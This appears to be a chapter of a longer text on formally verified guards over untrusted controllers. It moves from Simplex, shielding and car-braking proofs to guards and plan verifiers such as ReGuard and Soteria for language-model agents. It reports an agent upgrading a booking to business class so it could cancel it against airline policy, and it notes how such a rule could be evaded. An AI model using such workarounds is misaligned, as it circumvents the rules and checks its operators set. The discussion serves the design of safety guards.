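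The agent can safely affect some records because its actions can only reduce what the guard will allow. The assistant can change the prepaid card's balance only by spending, which leaves less money for later purchases. The list of actions in *Bounded Agents* works the same way, since it only grows during a session. Refunds, cancellations and new permissions allow more actions, so a person or the bank needs to confirm them.

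## Proofs about a simple guard over an untrusted controller

Control engineers had to deal with unpredictable decision-makers long before language models. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump has to be safe regardless. Engineers therefore prove that a small guard works and assume nothing about whoever, or whatever, makes the requests. The purchasing assistant's owner wants this kind of guarantee, but it depends on facts about the environment that are easier to establish for a car than for an office.

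### A simple controller behind a complex one

Sha (2001) described a design called Simplex, in which a complex, unverified controller runs the machine and a simple, reliable one takes over when the complex one's next command might be dangerous. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

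Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a team has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one:

```
start a timer
run fast_sort on the list            # it may only rearrange items
if it finishes in time and the result is in order:
    use the result
otherwise:
    use slow_sort                    # proved correct
```

A small verified program stops the fast sorter from adding, deleting or changing items, and checks the order of the result in a single pass. The output is always correct, even if the fast sorter is a person guessing the order. The timer runs outside the fast sorter, so a sorter that never finishes can't block the output.

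It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct. Simplex checks the easier question of whether the simple controller could still recover the machine after the command. If it might not, the guard rejects the command. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a complex modern flight controller and a second one based on control laws developed for the 747 and used for more than 25 years. The modern controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

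The older controller is a safe fallback, a simple action or controller that keeps the system safe when the guard overrides the untrusted controller. Sha requires a proof that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the guard or the fallback, which is the sixth premise. The proof must also show that the fallback runs in time and still works under every fault the designers have listed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) later applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. Before each decision, a guard called a shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The safety rule holds during training too, however slowly the learner improves. A harness could similarly offer a language model only the tools that the rules currently allow, but it would still have to check arguments such as the amount of a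 payment.

### Proving that a car stops in time

For a moving car, physics determines whether the fallback can still recover. A hybrid system combines software that acts in separate steps with something that changes continuously, such as a car's position. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, work through a car approaching a stop sign. KeYmaera is a program for proving facts about hybrid systems, and engineers have used it on models of trains, aircraft and surgical robots.

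In one version of the example, the controller may choose any acceleration within the car's physical limits, and may choose differently each time. The guard lets it choose only while enough road remains, and otherwise the car brakes. The proof has to hold for every possible choice, so it covers a careful driver, a faulty program and a language model.

Let v be the car's speed, A its greatest acceleration and b the braking it can always achieve. Let ε be the reaction bound, the longest time that can pass before the guard acts again. A car that brakes at rate b stops after v/b seconds and travels v²/(2b) in that time. If the guard has just allowed the car to accelerate, the worst case is as follows:

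1. The car accelerates at A for the full ε seconds and travels εv + Aε²/2.
2. Its speed is now v + Aε.
3. Braking from that speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b), which equals v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Adding the distances in steps 1 and 3 gives the rule. The guard may allow acceleration only if

free distance ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

To extend this from one decision to a whole journey, the proof shows that the free distance is at least v²/(2b) at every check, so the car can still stop. This is true at the start. If the guard allows acceleration, the rule ensures that the car can still stop at the next check, even if the check comes early or the controller chose a gentler acceleration. If the car brakes, its stopping distance shrinks by as much as the free distance does. The car therefore never passes the sign, however many decisions the controller makes.

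The proof needs only a lower limit on braking strength, not its exact value. Quesel and colleagues also add a factor for road conditions. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 0.1 needs about 43 metres, or about 53 if a wet road leaves it with 80 percent of its braking and accelerating force.

### Why the guard has to run the clock

The reaction bound matters far more than the weather. The table uses the same car:

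| Reaction bound ε | Free distance needed at 20 m/s | Free distance needed from a standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 43 m | 1.4 cm |
| 1 second | 69 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 seconds | 460 m | 140 m |

Suppose a language model drives the car and takes up to 10 seconds to reply. If the guard acts only when a reply arrives, ε is 10 seconds and the car needs 460 metres of clear road before it may speed up. If the guard checks the road every 0.1 seconds and brakes without waiting for the model, 43 metres are enough. The model can still take 10 seconds to reply, and its last choice stays in force until it makes another or the guard overrides it.

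Waiting for the model can be even worse than the table suggests, because a model service sometimes stops responding. Then ε has no upper limit, and no distance is long enough. Quesel and colleagues make the same point about sensor readings, since a car with no limit on the time between readings could drive indefinitely without a new one. The guard therefore has to control the timing itself instead of waiting for the model.

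The office's spending cap doesn't need a timer, because no money leaves the account while the gate holds a payment. But suppose the assistant signs up for a software trial that turns into a 600-euro subscription at midnight unless somebody cancels it. A gate that only checks the model's proposals can't prevent the charge if the model proposes nothing before midnight. The guard needs its own timer and a script that cancels the trial at, say, 22:00, which leaves time to alert a person if the cancellation fails.

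### Extending the proof to a controller that learns

The proof also assumes that the car moves as the equations predict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines such a proof with checks that run while the controller is learning. A method called ModelPlex derives the checks from the proof's model and produces a proof that they are correct.

One check compares each proposed action with those the proof allows, and the other compares the car's actual motion with what the equations predict. For example, a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds from 20 m/s should reach 20.2 m/s and travel 2.01 metres. If it reaches 20.5 m/s, perhaps because the road slopes downhill, the proof no longer applies to this car on this road.

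Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment matches the model, every state the learner reaches is safe, whichever learning method it uses. They tested this on a simulated car that learned to follow another car. After 100,000 training steps they started it from 12,848 positions, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash:

| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed properly |
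|---|---|---|---|
| With the checks | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without the checks | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

None of the cars with the checks crashed, as the theorem predicts. But 96 percent of them lost the car in front, so the controller still drove poorly even though the checks kept it safe.

The researchers then broke the theorem's assumption by randomly shifting the simulated car's relative position by 2 units, with a probability of 5 percent. The guarantee no longer held, but the checks still reduced the number of starting positions that led to a crash from 10,561 to 5.

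Fulton and Platzer's program compares each step with the equations only after the step happens, so it can't prevent harm during the step that reveals the error. Once it finds a mismatch, it lets the learner try any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that has turned out to be wrong. A guard over payments should block instead, since holding a payment back is usually safe. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that none of the earlier methods it reviews gives a formal guarantee when the model of the environment is wrong. It proposes a learning method for cases where nobody knows a single correct model in advance.

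### When every step is allowed but no safe one remains

A guard can approve every step and still let the system reach a state from which failure is certain. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), give an example from a simulated online shop. The user's budget is $50, but the cart holds seven items worth $469.89, and the agent can remove only five of them before checkout. An unguarded Llama model with 8 billion parameters removed these:

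| Item removed | Total in the cart | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

Every removal brings the cart closer to the budget, so a guard that checks only for progress would allow all five. But after the third removal, the best total the agent can reach is $50.99, so it has already failed, although the total doesn't show this until two steps later.

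Pandya and colleagues describe the remedy with a standard tool of control theory. A margin measures how far a state is from failure, such as the budget minus the cart's total. The value of a state is the worst margin that the system will meet from there on if it makes the best possible choices:

V(state) = maximum over all strategies of (minimum over all future times of the margin)

The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. If a guard allows only actions that lead to a state in this set, a safe action is always available. The braking rule likewise requires enough road to stop, because a rule that required only some road ahead would let the car reach a point where it is too late to stop.

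For a small system, a program can find the safe set by working backwards. It marks the failure states, then marks every state in which all actions lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it marks no new states. The unmarked states are safe. A realistic shop or office has far too many states for this method.

Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model to estimate the values. Their guard, ReGuard, learned in simulations to predict which actions lead to unavoidable failure and to replace them. In a driving simulation where the models read descriptions of obstacles, they compared it with larger models that received instructions to act as the guard:

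| Guard | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guard with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Much of the improvement came from predicting failures more than one action ahead. A monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure hardly improved success, even with a good recovery controller, because it reacted too late for the recovery to work. In the shopping task, ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts within the budget, the same as GPT-4o, while the three unguarded Llama models each kept 4 or 5.

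ReGuard uses definitions from control theory, but the theory's proofs don't apply to it because a trained model estimates its values. It detected only 56 percent of the actions from which its own recovery failed. In practice it is a judge trained on the consequences of actions, and its owner should expect errors as with any other judge. Training it also requires a simulator that produces reliable outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that many fields lack one, and there is no accurate simulator of an office's suppliers, for example.

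### Testing the assumptions on an office

The proof about the car needs a correct model of the environment, a known reaction bound, trustworthy sensors and a safe fallback from every state that the guard permits. Whether the purchasing assistant meets these conditions depends on the rule:

| Assumption | Spending cap | Cancelling the trial before midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | Every payment uses its own reservation and happens at most once | The supplier's cancellation page works as described |
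| Reaction bound | Not needed, since the gate holds the payment | The guard's timer plus the supplier's processing time |
| Trustworthy sensors | The office's own record of reservations | The supplier's confirmation |
| Safe fallback | Block the payment | Have the bank refuse the charge, if it can |

A few stable equations describe a braking car, but an outside service can change its behaviour at any time, and its documentation may have been wrong from the start. The model for the cap can be very small because it has to describe only the office's record and the path payments take.

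A correct proof can be worthless if the model is wrong. Quesel and colleagues show this with a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. A careless version of the model rules out any motion above that speed, so KeYmaera will prove that the car obeys the limit even with a controller that always accelerates. The programmer of the purchasing assistant could make the same mistake by assuming in the model that the bank rejects any payment above the cap, in which case every harness would pass, including one with no gate.

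The reaction bound is easy to establish for a program on the office's own computer, such as Khan's gate, which took about a millisecond per action. It is much harder to establish when the guard needs an outside service to act. If the supplier takes up to an hour to process a cancellation, starting at 22:00 is early enough, but few services publish such a limit. A designer who has to guess the limit can start earlier, but the result is then only as reliable as the guess.

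Fulton and Platzer assume that the learner can observe the entire state. Real cars don't meet this assumption exactly, but a sensor's error usually has a known limit. If a distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the guard can add half a metre to the distance it requires. The error in a supplier's order list that lags by two minutes has no such limit, because any number of orders may have arrived in that time. An attacker may also write the text that a tool returns, and can choose the error that does the most damage.

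Braking is a safe fallback for a car that still has room to stop. Blocking is an even better fallback for the cap, because it prevents overspending in every state and takes no time. But blocking is not safe when a job is half done, such as changing paper suppliers after the old contract has ended. If the new contract costs 520 euros, the guard will block it for exceeding the cap, and the office will have no permitted way to get paper. The guard should therefore check that the new contract fits the cap before it lets the assistant cancel the old one.

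### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that looks for such dead ends before the agent acts. A language model first writes its plan as a kind of flow chart in a small programming language. Each step can call a tool, and conditions on the results determine which step comes next. Each tool has a contract stating what it requires and guarantees. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

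Dafny, an automatic proof tool, then checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through the plan obeys the policy. In one example, the plan looks up a flight booking, checks that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and then cancels it. The airline's policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already taken one of the flights. The plan omits that check, so Dafny rejects it before any tool runs. The model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.

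An agent may depart from its plan, and some plans never pass every check. Soteria therefore also has a gate that checks each call against the rules and earlier calls. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to look for another way to proceed.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four older models on 207 tasks. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule:

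| Model | Tasks | No guard | Best of three other guards | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| | Shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| | Files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| | Shop | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| | Files and documents | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

With Soteria, the agents broke no rules in any of these tests. To check for violations, He and colleagues used the same rules that the gate enforces, so the result shows that the gate works but not that the rules are complete. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules they had written wrongly and added others that were missing.

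On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unproved plan, 10 times when Dafny checked the plan, and 12 times when the plan was broken into reusable parts. Violations fell to zero only when the gate was added. The plan mainly helps the agent finish. In *The Verifier Tax*, agents usually looped or stalled after a block, perhaps because they had no such plan to return to.

The benefit of planning is less certain than the table suggests. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, which allowed only three attempts at each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and a simpler rule-based monitor averaged 48.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. The file tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell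 from $0.97 to $0.43.

One of the unguarded runs shows how a formal rule can fail to capture the intent of a policy. A customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The airline lets customers cancel business-class tickets, so GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it, which He and colleagues call a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had checked for flights already taken. But its rule on who may cancel accepts any booking that an earlier look-up showed as business class. An agent could apparently upgrade the ticket, look it up again and then cancel it without breaking that rule. To prevent this, the rule would have to use the ticket's class at the start of the conversation.

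Soteria's proofs also assume the tools behave as their contracts describe. Soteria adds a call to its history only after the tool returns a result. When a call times out, Soteria reports the error to the model, which can retry. If a 240-euro payment goes through but the reply is lost, the history doesn't contain the payment, and a retry may send it again. The proof about the plan would still be correct, but the fourth premise would have failed in a part of the system the proof doesn't cover.

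### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using this approach for the most powerful AI systems. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

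They argue that testing finds only the failures that the tests happen to trigger. A proof at least has written assumptions that other people can examine. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the AI system, because it can be about a guard over the system's outputs, as in Simplex.

Later that year, Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and that what it shows about the physical world depends on the model and on measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson argued that neither is good enough for the threats that worry people most. No available model can establish whether an arbitrary DNA sequence would harm people. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in January 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which argues in part that a world model doesn't have to be complete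 or exact, because its builders can make it err on the side of caution.

The car example supports Ammann, because its proof requires only a lower limit on the strength of the brakes, not the exact strength. The spending cap similarly limits the loss from a fraudulent invoice without identifying the fraud. But caution can rule out most of the useful work. If nobody can tell in advance whether a clause in a contract would ruin the office, the only cautious rule is to let the assistant sign nothing. The disagreement is therefore about how many valuable tasks remain possible under a cautious model, which varies by the kind of task.

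Soteria's results suggest that writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle. With GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, 65 of 68 airline plans passed every check within the allowed attempts. People still had to spend a few hours on the rules for each set of tasks, and some of those rules were wrong. Dantas and colleagues, whose review predates Soteria, found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the rules and useful. They gave the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, so better studies could change these conclusions considerably.
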